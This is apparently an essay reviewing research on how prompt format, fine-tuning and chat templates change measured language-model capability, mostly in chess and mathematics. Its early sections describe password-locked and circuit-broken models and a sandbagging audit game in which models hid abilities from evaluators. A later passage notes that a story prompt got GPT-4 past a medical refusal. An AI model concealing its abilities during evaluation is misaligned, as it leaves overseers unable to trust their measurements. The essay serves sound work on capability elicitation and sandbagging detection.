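To find out whether fine-tuning can recover a hidden ability, it helps to know for certain that the ability is there. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, arranged this by hiding it themselves. They trained models on two sets of examples at once:

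{(x, weak answer)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong answer)}

The model learns to answer a question well if the password surrounds it and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. The password is the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" The score with the password serves as a ceiling, and the experimenters measure how close the model gets to it without the password after fine-tuning.

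| Task | Locked model | Weaker model it imitated | After training on good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | DeepSeek 7B Coder | Pythia 1B | Close to the ceiling, with very few examples |
| Mathematics | DeepSeek 7B Math | Pythia 1B | Close to the ceiling, with very few examples |
| Explaining bugs in code | DeepSeek 7B Coder | Pythia 1B | Fast improvement, but well short of the ceiling |
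| MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test | Mistral 7B | Pythia 7B | Close to the ceiling, with a few hundred examples |

On the tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. A multiple-choice answer is only one letter, so each example provides much less information. The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. With answers written by the weaker Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama 7B itself but often stayed far below their ceilings, regardless of the number of examples.

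Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and needs no demonstrations. It recovered most of the coding ability but did worse in mathematics when the locked model was imitating Pythia 1B. Pythia 1B is so bad at mathematics that the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

One variant used the problem's format as the password. The model learned to answer mathematics problems well when they were in English with LaTeX formulas, and poorly when they were in Spanish with plain-text formulas. Fine-tuning on a few correct examples in the Spanish format was enough to remove this format gap, which is the opposite of the chess result.

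At least two things could explain the difference. First, Greenblatt and colleagues updated all the model's weights and tried different numbers of epochs to find one that worked well. When they trained on a single demonstration, they tried 256, 512 and 1,024 epochs. The chess study describes no such search. Second, Greenblatt and colleagues had just trained the strong behavior into the model, so it was easier to recover. They warn that good answers may be less "salient" in a model that fails by accident, which would make their results less informative about accidental failures than about deliberate ones. Their toy experiment gives this some support. Small models that had the lock from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it afterwards.

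### Later tests of fine-tuning

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with other methods on password-locked models and a tougher variety that used "circuit-breaking", which trains a model to divert its internal activity when the password is missing. The tasks were code generation and multiple-choice questions, some about hazardous knowledge. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden ability, but only fine-tuning worked for code. Steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activity, failed. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

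Le and colleagues repeated the test on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using school science questions. They report the share of the lost score that returned:

R = (S_after training − S_locked) / (S_password − S_locked)

The lock lowered these models' accuracy by 77 to 98 percentage points, and fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% of the loss. R can exceed 100% because a fine-tuned model may do better than it did with the password. When Le and colleagues added circuit-breaking, fine-tuning recovered no more than 19%, even though the password still brought the model within four points of its original accuracy. Failed fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that an ability is missing. But circuit-breaking is a deliberate defense, and an awkward prompt is unlikely to produce anything similar.

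Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested much larger models. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during an evaluation. One team trained five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team had to find those two. Prompting was unreliable, but training on one correct answer from Claude Opus 4 fully restored the performance of Cedar, a sandbagging model based on Llama 3.3 70B. After the game, the same method also worked on the other sandbagger, Oak, raising its score on a set of hacking challenges by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13.

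Honest models also improved after training on one example. One gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions, and the small reference model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. Taylor and colleagues were looking for sandbagging, so they treat these gains as false alarms, but the gains may also point to a problem with prompt format. One example can hardly teach a model much science, so a 10-point gain suggests that the model scored below its ability with the original prompt. But part of the gain may be luck, because the team kept whichever epoch scored highest on the evaluation itself.

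Nearly all the models also reached almost 100% at tic-tac-toe after seeing one winning game. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration. The gain is therefore not evidence of how well the models could already play.

### When fine-tuning is a good check

The chess study and the password experiments are compatible if fine-tuning works well for abilities the model already comes close to showing and less reliably for others. There is some evidence for this in models that weren't deliberately locked. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that a badly matched chat template can severely impair a base model's mathematical reasoning, and that reinforcement learning then restores it. But an evaluator usually can't know in advance how close a model is to showing an ability.

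Fine-tuning under one format gives another lower bound on capability, often a much higher one than prompting alone. The evaluator has to fine-tune under at least two formats and compare the results to learn whether the format is still lowering the score. If a model scores higher with one format before fine-tuning than it does with another format after fine-tuning, the training has clearly failed to make up for the format. If the fine-tuned models reach the same score and mostly give the same answers, format is probably no longer the main limit.

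The formats need to differ in structure as well as wording. Someone who tested only whole-game chess prompts would have seen all the models converge and might have concluded that layout didn't matter. Similar scores are also weaker evidence that layout doesn't matter when they are all low, as they were for the chess models that Hwang and colleagues trained.

A gap that remains after fine-tuning is informative only if the training was good enough. This requires correct demonstrations or, for reinforcement learning, a model that already succeeds some of the time. The evaluator should try several learning rates and random seeds, and continue training until the score stops rising. Training on the task being measured is safer than training on a related one. Examples from other tasks helped with Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, but not with Oak, which sandbagged on only one task.

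It is best to fine-tune on few demonstrations and test on different questions, because a large training set can teach the ability the evaluator wants to measure. Taylor and colleagues warn that demonstrations from another model may disrupt how a reasoning model reasons, so even a small training set could lower its score for reasons unrelated to the prompt.

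## Why a familiar document format can help

Fine-tuning closes some performance gaps between formats but not others, which suggests that the gaps have more than one cause. A prompt may resemble the wrong kind of text, contain strings that the model handles badly, or require knowledge that the model can reproduce only in another layout. Chat tuning may also have made the model more likely to refuse or less able to answer.

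### The kind of text a prompt resembles

Pretraining text contains games by grandmasters and games by beginners, and both textbooks and wrong answers on forums. To predict the next token well, a model has to pick up what kind of document it is continuing. If d stands for a kind of document, the probability of an answer is a weighted average over the kinds:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ_d p(answer | d, prompt) × p(d | prompt)

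Suppose a model finds the best move 60% of the time when it continues a strong player's game and 20% of the time when it continues a weak player's. If the prompt leads the model to assign a 30% probability to the game being a strong player's, it finds the best move 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20% = 32% of the time. A prompt that raises that probability to 90% raises the total to 56%. The model's chess ability is the same under both prompts, since the 60% and 20% rates haven't changed, and raising the probability further can't bring the total above 60%.

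*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) used this formula to explain few-shot prompts. Its example prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", and ends with "Marie Curie was". Biographies often give a name and then a nationality, so the examples raise the weight of that kind of text, and GPT-3's most probable continuation is "Polish".

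By Bayes' rule, each new piece of text multiplies the odds of one kind of document over another by the ratio of the text's probability in the first kind to its probability in the second. Five moves that are each twice as likely in a strong game as in a weak one multiply the odds of a strong game by 32. In the chess example, they would raise the weight of "strong game" from 0.3 to 0.93.

Few-shot prompts are odd documents, however, because no biography jumps from one person's nationality to another person's name. Xie and colleagues proved that a model which had learned its training distribution perfectly could still reach the best possible accuracy with enough examples. The main condition is that, for every other kind of document θ,

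Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ\*‖θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

Here θ\* is the intended kind, and KLⱼ measures how much the predictions for the two kinds differ at the j-th token of an example. The terms on the right account for misleading evidence from the way each example starts and from the separators between examples. Longer examples increase only the left side, which makes the condition easier to meet.

The researchers also trained small models on artificial documents of five known kinds. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In one set of tests, it also rose with model size, from 60% with 4 layers to 81% with 12 and 85% with 16, although the two larger models predicted ordinary text equally well. Examples didn't help when the prompts came from kinds of document absent from the training data. Reordering four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points. In some settings a prompt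 without examples beat one with a few, perhaps because the unnatural layout was distracting at first. That would fit the lower score of the GPT-3 translation prompt after Reynolds and McDonell added an example.

The formula alone explains nothing, since any probability can be split up this way. It becomes an explanation if a prompt changes the weights but not the model's skill within each kind of document. Chess offers some evidence that this happens. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, gave gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct a PGN header naming Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, with ratings of 2900 and 2800. The game began `1. e4 e5 2. Ke2`. White's king move is a joke opening called the Bongcloud, and a player who wanted to win would reply by developing a piece. The model replied Ke7, which is the same joke and one of the worst moves available. Human opponents often answer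 the Bongcloud this way, so the model was continuing the game in its prompt rather than playing to win.

One silly move outweighed a header that described two of the best players in history. This may be why Acher found that changing the names and ratings made no real difference, since the moves are much stronger evidence of the players' skill.

Carlini also gave the model puzzle positions preceded by either the real game or a legal but absurd sequence of moves that led to the same position. The model solved only half as many puzzles with the absurd history. It may have predicted the kind of moves weak players make, or it may have failed to track the board. Counting illegal moves would help distinguish these explanations, because weak players' recorded games still consist of legal moves.

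### Familiar strings and familiar tasks

A prompt may also work better simply because the model has seen many similar strings. *Perplexity* measures how predictable a model finds a string s of n tokens:

PPL(s) = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) wrote about a hundred or more paraphrases of the instruction for each of several tasks. They compared each prompt's perplexity with its performance on OPT and Bloom, two families of open base models.

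Prompt wording greatly affected accuracy at sorting news articles by topic. OPT 175B got 41% right when asked what "this piece of news" was regarding and 71% when asked for the most accurate label. Across prompts for this task, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.77, so more predictable prompts tended to do better. But the correlation varied by task and was slightly positive for film reviews and offensive tweets. Picking the three most predictable prompts beat the average handwritten prompt by only 1.8 points on OPT and 2.3 on Bloom, but lowered Bloom's accuracy on news topics by 12.5 points.

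These correlations don't show that familiarity causes the better scores. In the word-translation task, prompts with quotation marks around the words were both more predictable and more successful. But an opening quotation mark also signals that the translated word should come next, which would help even if the prompt were unfamiliar. Among the prompts with quotation marks, the correlations for OPT 175B were still negative but weaker, at −0.28 to −0.38. Perplexity therefore seems useful for choosing which prompts to try first, but not for predicting which will perform best.

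The familiarity of the task has a much larger effect. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two. A shift of two is no harder than the others, but it is much rarer in web text.

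The probability of the answer matters too. With a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, which is common on message boards, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of improbable strings of words. It encoded only 21% of the ordinary sentences, although encoding and decoding are the same operation at that shift. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the probability of the output generally matters more than that of the input. If so, a document prompt may help more by making the right answer a likely continuation than by making the question look familiar.

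The cipher results compare different tasks, so they aren't format gaps. Two other experiments in the paper kept the problem the same:

- GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46% of the time in digits, 39% in lowercase words and 17% in words with alternating capitals. Alternating capitals also split words into unusual tokens, which may account for much of the drop.
- Models were better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32 if the prompt mentioned converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The researchers used only numbers above 500 that were not multiples of ten, to make memorized conversions unlikely. But an added sentence with no new information, which said only that the task was to return an answer based on an input, also helped. Familiarity with temperature conversion can't explain that.

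The accuracy of reasoning models depends less on how common a task is. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. GPT-4 had formed acronyms correctly from the first letters of words 76% of the time and from the second letters 3% of the time. o1-preview scored 100% and 99.9%, though it used far more reasoning tokens on the rare version. On harder tests, such as sorting words that all began with "i", it again did better on common tasks than on rare ones. Its accuracy also still depended heavily on the probability of the answer, ranging from 47% to 92% on ciphers. Today's models are much stronger than o1-preview and may well do all these tasks without errors, but the same effect could appear on problems that are hard for them.

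### Knowledge stored in one layout

A model may fail to answer a clear and familiar question about something it can recite. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half the people, and then asked about the other half.

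With one biography per person, the model could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. It did best on birth dates, which always came straight after the name, but even there it scored only 33%. Larger models and more passes through the data did not solve the problem. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

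To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read the facts from the model's internal activity at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, a classifier could almost always name the employer just before it appeared in the text, but only about 2% of the time at earlier points. The model had apparently linked the employer to the preceding sentences rather than to the person's name. With five varied biographies, the classifiers could read nearly every fact as soon as the name appeared.

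This gives document framing an advantage unrelated to style. A prompt that repeats the biography up to the employer contains all the text the model needs to recall the employer, while a question contains only the name. Most facts in popular benchmarks appear online in many wordings, so the advantage should mainly apply to rare facts and skills that people record in a single notation.

Chess may be one of those skills, which could be why GPT-3.5 still played worse from move-by-move prompts after fine-tuning, but this is only a guess.

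### What chat tuning changes

A chat-tuned model may be able to produce an answer and still not give it. Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, tested this in 2023 with ChatGPT, whose training data officially ended in September 2021. They listed the nominees for the 2022 Oscars and either asked directly who was most likely to win or asked for a scene in which a family watches the presenter announce the winner. Both prompts were chat messages, but a reply to the second is a piece of fiction. Research assistants ran each prompt 100 times. GPT-4 named the actual winner this often:

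| Award | Direct question | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Best Actor | 19% | 97% |
| Best Supporting Actor | 25% | 100% |
| Best Actress | 13% | 42% |
| Best Supporting Actress | 35% | 99% |
| Best Picture | 2% | 18% |

Much of the improvement came from GPT-4 naming a single nominee more often. When asked directly about Best Actor, it named a single nominee in 26 runs and was right in 19 of them, or 73%. In the other runs it gave several names or none. With the story prompt, it gave a single name in 97 runs. At the same 73% accuracy, those 97 answers would have given a score of 71%, so about two-thirds of the gain came from the extra answers.

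For Best Actress, by contrast, GPT-4 named one nominee in about 60 of the direct runs and was right in 13, hardly better than picking one of the five at random. In the stories it was right 42% of the time, so the story must have changed the prediction as well as how often GPT-4 made one. A story doesn't always improve the prediction, though. GPT-3.5 mostly chose Kristen Stewart when asked directly and Olivia Colman in the stories, and both were wrong.

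The results are less impressive than they look because there were only five awards to predict, and running one prompt a hundred times only measures how consistent a model is. Naming the right supporting actor in all 100 runs also looks more like memory than forecasting. Pham and Cunningham checked for leaked data by asking about lottery numbers, college basketball and box-office results from 2022, and the models failed. These checks make a leak less likely but can't rule one out for the Oscars. If there was a leak, the experiment would still show that the story elicited knowledge the direct question didn't, but it would be weak evidence of forecasting ability.

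Later work found no general benefit from stories. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) tested models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and found that, with the same news articles, they did worse when given a narrative prompt. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested 38 prompts and found that small changes to the prompt rarely helped and sometimes hurt.

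An earlier paper, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), may explain some of this. It suggests, from anecdotal evidence, that GPT-3.5 may treat text about the future as fiction. If so, a story prompt elicits what would plausibly happen in a story. That helps if the model would otherwise refuse to answer, but may hurt if it was already willing to make a careful forecast.

Many people describe the assistant as a character that the model has learned to write. In the mixture formula, d then stands for a speaker instead of a kind of document, and chat tuning gives nearly all the weight to one speaker, a helpful and cautious assistant, whenever the chat template appears. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) gives a related account, in which prompts and steering both change how strongly a model favors one concept, which could be a character,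 over others.

Pham and Cunningham give an example that fits this account. When they described a headache and blood in the urine, GPT-4 declined to diagnose the problem and recommended seeing a doctor. They then asked for a scene from a Tennessee Williams play about a patient with much the same symptoms, and GPT-4 wrote a doctor who mentioned a urinary tract infection, kidney stones and possibly cancer.

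The choice of character also affected their economic forecasts. GPT-4 refused to predict inflation when asked directly, and it gave poor figures when it wrote a lecture by an unnamed economist. When it wrote a speech by Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, its figures were closer to the public's expectations at the time, though not to actual inflation. But the two prompts also differed in the months they covered and in other details, so the speaker may not be the only cause.

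On this account, a refusal shows what the assistant would say but little about what the model could write as another character. The same might apply to skill. If the training text contains few assistants who play chess well, a model could write an assistant who plays badly even though it can continue a grandmaster's game. No experiment here tests that directly, and a simpler explanation for the doctor example is that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to decline medical questions but not requests for plays.

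It is harder to show that chat tuning has damaged an ability. A low score under a chat prompt isn't enough evidence, since GPT-4o scored low at chess and then recovered. A proper test would compare a base model with its chat-tuned version, using the document format that suits the base model best, then measure whether a little fine-tuning restores any loss.

### What the explanations predict

The explanations differ in what should happen when an evaluator adds examples, fine-tunes the model in its weaker format or moves to a larger model. Some of these predictions come from the experiments above, and the rest are inferences:

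| Cause of the gap | Solved examples | Fine-tuning | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt resembles the wrong kind of text | Help more as their number grows | A few demonstrations close the gap | Smaller gap, since it needs fewer cues |
| Strings are unfamiliar | Help somewhat | Gap narrows with practice | Gap may remain |
| Knowledge is tied to another layout | Help little | Helps little with facts outside the training set | Gap remains |
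| Assistant holds back | Help if they show direct answers | A few demonstrations close the gap | No clear prediction |
| Chat tuning damaged the ability | Help little | Slow gains as the model relearns | No clear prediction |

A model may fail a task because the assistant is holding back or because the prompt resembles the wrong kind of text. Both explanations lead to almost the same predictions, so an evaluator has to read the failed outputs to tell them apart. Refusals and lists of candidate answers suggest that the assistant is holding back, while confident but poor answers suggest that the prompt resembles the wrong kind of text.

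Several causes can also operate at once. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when problems came in a particular format. Those models' rapid recovery fits the first row, but GPT-3.5's chess gap after fine-tuning fits the second or third row better.

### When chat is the familiar format

These explanations all suggest that a prompt helps when it matches the layout in which the model learned the task, which for many newer models may be a conversation. For example, when Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions and answers about half of the people into pretraining, instead of saving them for fine-tuning, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though each person still had only one biography. Raising the share of questions in the mix improved the result further, and Allen-Zhu and Li recommend that developers include more such data in pretraining.

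A base model whose pretraining data contains many questions with answers, or many chat transcripts, may treat a chat prompt as an ordinary document. This may explain some surprising mathematics scores from Qwen's base models. The mixture formula also suggests this, because conversations start with more weight if they make up more of the training text.

If later training rewards a model for solving problems but uses only chat format, the model may learn to write out its working only after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. A bare document prompt could then produce an answer without working and understate the model's ability, just as a chat prompt understated GPT-3.5's ability at chess.

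## Chat templates on base models: the mathematics results

A chat template could raise a base model's score by marking the text as a question about to be answered, or lower it by surrounding the question with markers the model has rarely seen. Researchers who tested open base models on mathematics found both effects. For Alibaba's Qwen models, the template lowered scores enough to cast doubt on several claims about reinforcement learning.

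### Three prompts for the same problems

Liu and colleagues were studying R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on example conversations. This kind of training needs a prompt that gets a base model to answer questions. They compared three:

- The *R1 template* is a plain-text description of a conversation between a User and an Assistant. It explains that the Assistant reasons before answering, gives the question, and ends with a tag that opens the Assistant's reasoning.
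- The *Qwen-Math template* puts special markers around each turn. Its system message asks the model to reason step by step and put the final answer in a LaTeX box.
- *No template* means the question and nothing else.

The R1 template is a borderline case of chat framing because it presents the question as a turn in a conversation but uses only ordinary characters.

Liu and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5-Math base models on five benchmarks. They always took the most probable next token (greedy decoding) and cut off answers at 3,000 tokens, because these models can handle only about 4,000 tokens at once. For comparison, they also used a conventional few-shot prompt with four solved examples. The scores are percentages:

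| Model and benchmark | Four examples | R1 template | Qwen-Math template | No template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B** | | | | |
| AIME 2024 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| AMC | 20.0 | 9.6 | 32.5 | 43.4 |
| MATH-500 | 50.4 | 21.2 | 33.0 | 61.8 |
| Minerva Math | 12.1 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 15.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 15.9 | 2.2 | 22.8 | 28.4 |
| Average | 19.7 | 7.9 | 24.2 | 33.1 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** | | | | |
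| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| AMC | 22.5 | 0.0 | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| MATH-500 | 61.6 | 0.0 | 50.6 | 69.0 |
| Minerva Math | 10.7 | 0.0 | 9.9 | 21.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 20.9 | 0.1 | 16.6 | 34.7 |
| Average | 23.8 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 38.2 |

The paper's score of 0.2 for the 7B model on AIME 2024 without a template is almost certainly a misprint for 20.0. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a single run can score 16.7% or 20.0% but not 0.2%, and only 20.0 gives the printed average of 38.2.

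The larger model scored about 60% higher, in relative terms, with the bare question than with the four-example prompt. The Qwen-Math template beat the bare question only once, by one AIME problem on the smaller model. With the R1 template, the 7B model scored almost zero, although its weights were the same as in the other columns. The scores alone do not show whether an answer was wrong or the scorer failed to find it.

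### Why other base models needed a template

In another test, Liu and colleagues gave six base models 500 questions from the training set of MATH, a large collection of competition problems. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each output tried to answer the question or continued the text. Llama-3.1-8B and the two DeepSeek models tried to answer more often with the R1 template than without one. Without a template, DeepSeek-V3-Base tried to answer least often, while all three Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every question.

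Llama and DeepSeek behaved as expected of base models. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) describes a base model that continued a multiple-choice question with a wrong answer and then explained why that answer was wrong. A scorer that read only the first letter would have counted this as a reasoning error, even though the model was writing plausible teaching material.

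Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining data included question-and-answer pairs of the kind used to train chat models. Liu and colleagues therefore suspect that Alibaba joined each question directly to its answer and trained on the combined text. If so, a bare question is a format these models were pretrained on.

The same paper reports a similar experiment, in which a small Llama model, already trained further on mathematical text, was trained on joined questions and answers. With the R1 template, its average score rose from 0.1% before reinforcement learning to 20.7% afterwards. The version without the joined text went from 6.0% to 14.8%. The near-zero starting score resembles that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same template. But a score on bare questions would have tested more directly the hypothesis that Qwen was trained on joined text, and outsiders can't inspect Qwen's data.

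### How a poor format inflates a training gain

Suppose a model scores b₁ before training in a poor format, b₂ before training in a better one, and a after training. A paper that measures only b₁ and a reports a gain of

a − b₁ = (b₂ − b₁) + (a − b₂)

The first bracket is the untrained model's format gap. Only the second measures improvement on what the model could already do, and it may overstate that improvement, because a better prompt might raise the untrained model's score further.

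Liu and colleagues' own trained 7B model averaged 51.4%, 24.9 points above the base model's score with the Qwen-Math template. Deleting the template alone raised the base model's average by 11.7 points. On MATH-500, deleting it accounted for 18.4 of the 29.4 points between the two models.

They also trained the 1.5B model under each of the three prompts. With a suitable set of training questions, every version ended near 40%. The apparent gain was therefore about 32 points with the R1 template, 16 with the Qwen-Math template and 7 with the bare question. Under the Qwen-Math template, the best training set was a collection of grade-school problems, which nearly doubled the score on much harder tests. Those problems probably trained the model to use mathematics it had already learned despite the template, since it is hard to see how they could have taught it competition mathematics.

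In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) checked seven widely shared papers for this problem. They compared each paper's starting scores with Qwen's official figures or with a standardized evaluation of the same models. Most of the papers had reported starting scores that were much too low, and in several cases the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did in a proper evaluation. Chandak and colleagues attributed the shortfalls to prompts, answer parsing, sampling temperature and token limits. They admit that the comparison is not fully fair, because some of Qwen's official scores used solved examples while the papers used none. They argue that training said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few solved examples, which seems right to me as a minimum standard.

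Format does not account for every gain, though. In a Qwen3-4B training run described in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), accuracy on the training problems rose from 7% to about 50%, while the share of outputs with no valid final answer fell from 41% to 3%. If valid answers had been right as often as they were before training, the drop in invalid outputs would have raised accuracy only to about 12%. The rest of the gain came from better answers, whose median length also grew from 521 to 3,917 tokens.

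### Training on random rewards

The most surprising of the seven papers claimed that a model could improve even if its rewards were unrelated to correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often gained nothing from rewards unrelated to correctness.

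The proposed explanation involves the training algorithm, GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and makes the tokens in the better-rewarded ones more probable. Random rewards should push a token's probability up as often as down. But GRPO also limits how far that probability can move in one update, usually to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. Once the probability passes either limit, only rewards that push it back affect the update.

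In a worked example from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and the corrections on the two sides roughly balance. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the upward correction applies, so tokens that were already likely become more likely. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias in a toy problem with two equally good actions. GRPO came to favor whichever action had been more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, did not.

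Random rewards can therefore strengthen a model's habits. Qwen2.5-Math often works through problems by writing Python code, a useful habit even though it cannot run the code. Shao and colleagues found that the share of answers containing such code rose from 65% to over 90% during training.

A prompt can have a similar effect without any training. In a follow-up post, the Spurious Rewards team reported that adding the sentence "Let's solve this using Python." raised the untrained 7B model's MATH-500 score by 15.0 points. A prompt of meaningless Latin-style placeholder text raised it by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, nearly as much as training on random rewards. The familiarity explanation doesn't easily account for the gain from placeholder text.

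Chandak and colleagues' criticism also applies to *Spurious Rewards*, which reported a baseline of about 49% on MATH-500, whereas the standardized evaluation had put the same model at 64.3%. Measured from the higher baseline, random rewards added roughly 6 points instead of 21. One reader replied that a better evaluation might also have raised the scores after training, leaving the gain unchanged. Chandak and colleagues agreed that re-testing all the models would be better, but knew of no released weights to test. The reader concluded only that the papers had given too little evidence for their claims.

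Experiments by Wu and colleagues support the criticism. When they repeated the random-reward training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score mostly rose towards the 72.2% that the untrained model already reached on bare questions.

### Remembered problems

The bare-question score may itself be too high, because MATH-500 is public and the Qwen models may have memorized some of its problems.

Wu and colleagues tested this by giving models only the first part of each problem and letting them continue. After the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the MATH-500 problem word for word and then solved it. The table shows how often models completed a problem exactly from its first 60%:

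| Base model | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 42.2% | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 33.7% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

AIME 2025 and the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench came out after the Qwen2.5 models, so the zeros are expected if the other figures reflect memorization. A model could hardly guess the exact wording of half the problems in MATH-500.

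Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly when given only 60% of the text, compared with 2.4% for Llama. The Llama figure is weak evidence, however, because Llama answered only 1.6% correctly when given the whole question, presumably because it needs a template to answer at all. The completion test is a fairer comparison because it doesn't require a template.

Remembering a question is not the same as remembering its answer, and a model could recall a problem and then solve it honestly. Fresh problems help to separate memory from format. If the bare question helps only by calling up remembered items, its advantage should disappear on problems the model has never seen. Wu and colleagues' appendix contains the numbers needed to check this. Each cell gives the score without the chat template, then with it, averaged over 16 sampled answers:

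| Base model | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | Minerva Math | LiveMathBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 68.5 / 48.8 | 6.9 / 3.5 | 11.4 / 8.9 | 9.5 / 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.2 / 38.2 | 7.9 / 0.6 | 10.7 / 8.2 | 7.8 / 5.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 67.3 / 37.9 | 8.5 / 4.8 | 9.3 / 12.5 | 8.0 / 6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 69.5 / 63.4 | 10.2 / 9.6 | 9.9 / 17.9 | 8.1 / 7.4 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 72.1 / 69.5 | 10.8 / 10.4 | 8.5 / 19.4 | 9.3 / 11.1 |

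The Qwen2.5 models scored highest with the bare question on every benchmark, including the fresh problems. Memorization therefore can't fully explain the gap between formats, although the size of the gap on the fresh problems is uncertain because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems and LiveMathBench has 100.

The Qwen3 models show a different pattern. Although Minerva Math is an older benchmark, these models could almost never complete its problems from partial text, and all three scored higher on it with the template. The 14B model also scored higher with the template on LiveMathBench. But it scored slightly higher without one on MATH-500, where it could complete 44% of the problems from their first 60%. Memorization may be raising its MATH-500 score without the template. Choosing a format for this model by its MATH-500 score would mean omitting the template, which more than halves its score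 on Minerva Math.

### Memory and random rewards

Wu and colleagues think memory also explains the gains from random rewards. To test this, they generated arithmetic problems of up to 20 steps that no model could have seen, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 5-step and 10-step ones. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, while rewarding wrong answers made it collapse. Random rewards produced at most small, unstable gains, which faded on the 10-step problems. Wu and colleagues attribute these gains to the model learning the answer format.

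This result shows that random rewards don't help with everything, but it doesn't establish that memorization is the reason they help on MATH-500. The arithmetic problems were new, but they were also difficult and had long decimal answers. GRPO's bias favors any token that is already likely, whether through memorization or reasoning. A better test would use new problems that the model solves about as often as those in MATH-500.

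*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traced activity inside Qwen2.5 models and reported a circuit that retrieves memorized solutions after training on spurious rewards. However, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens, which contain no benchmark problems. The results differed sharply depending on whether a mathematics instruction came before the random tokens, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. At least some of the effect therefore depends on how a model responds to a prompt that looks like mathematics.

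A check for leaked problems may miss them if it covers only the base model. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* describes models deliberately trained on test items. After another 25 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining, the inflated scores could fall almost to normal, but later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on clean data brought the leaked information back.

### Newer base models

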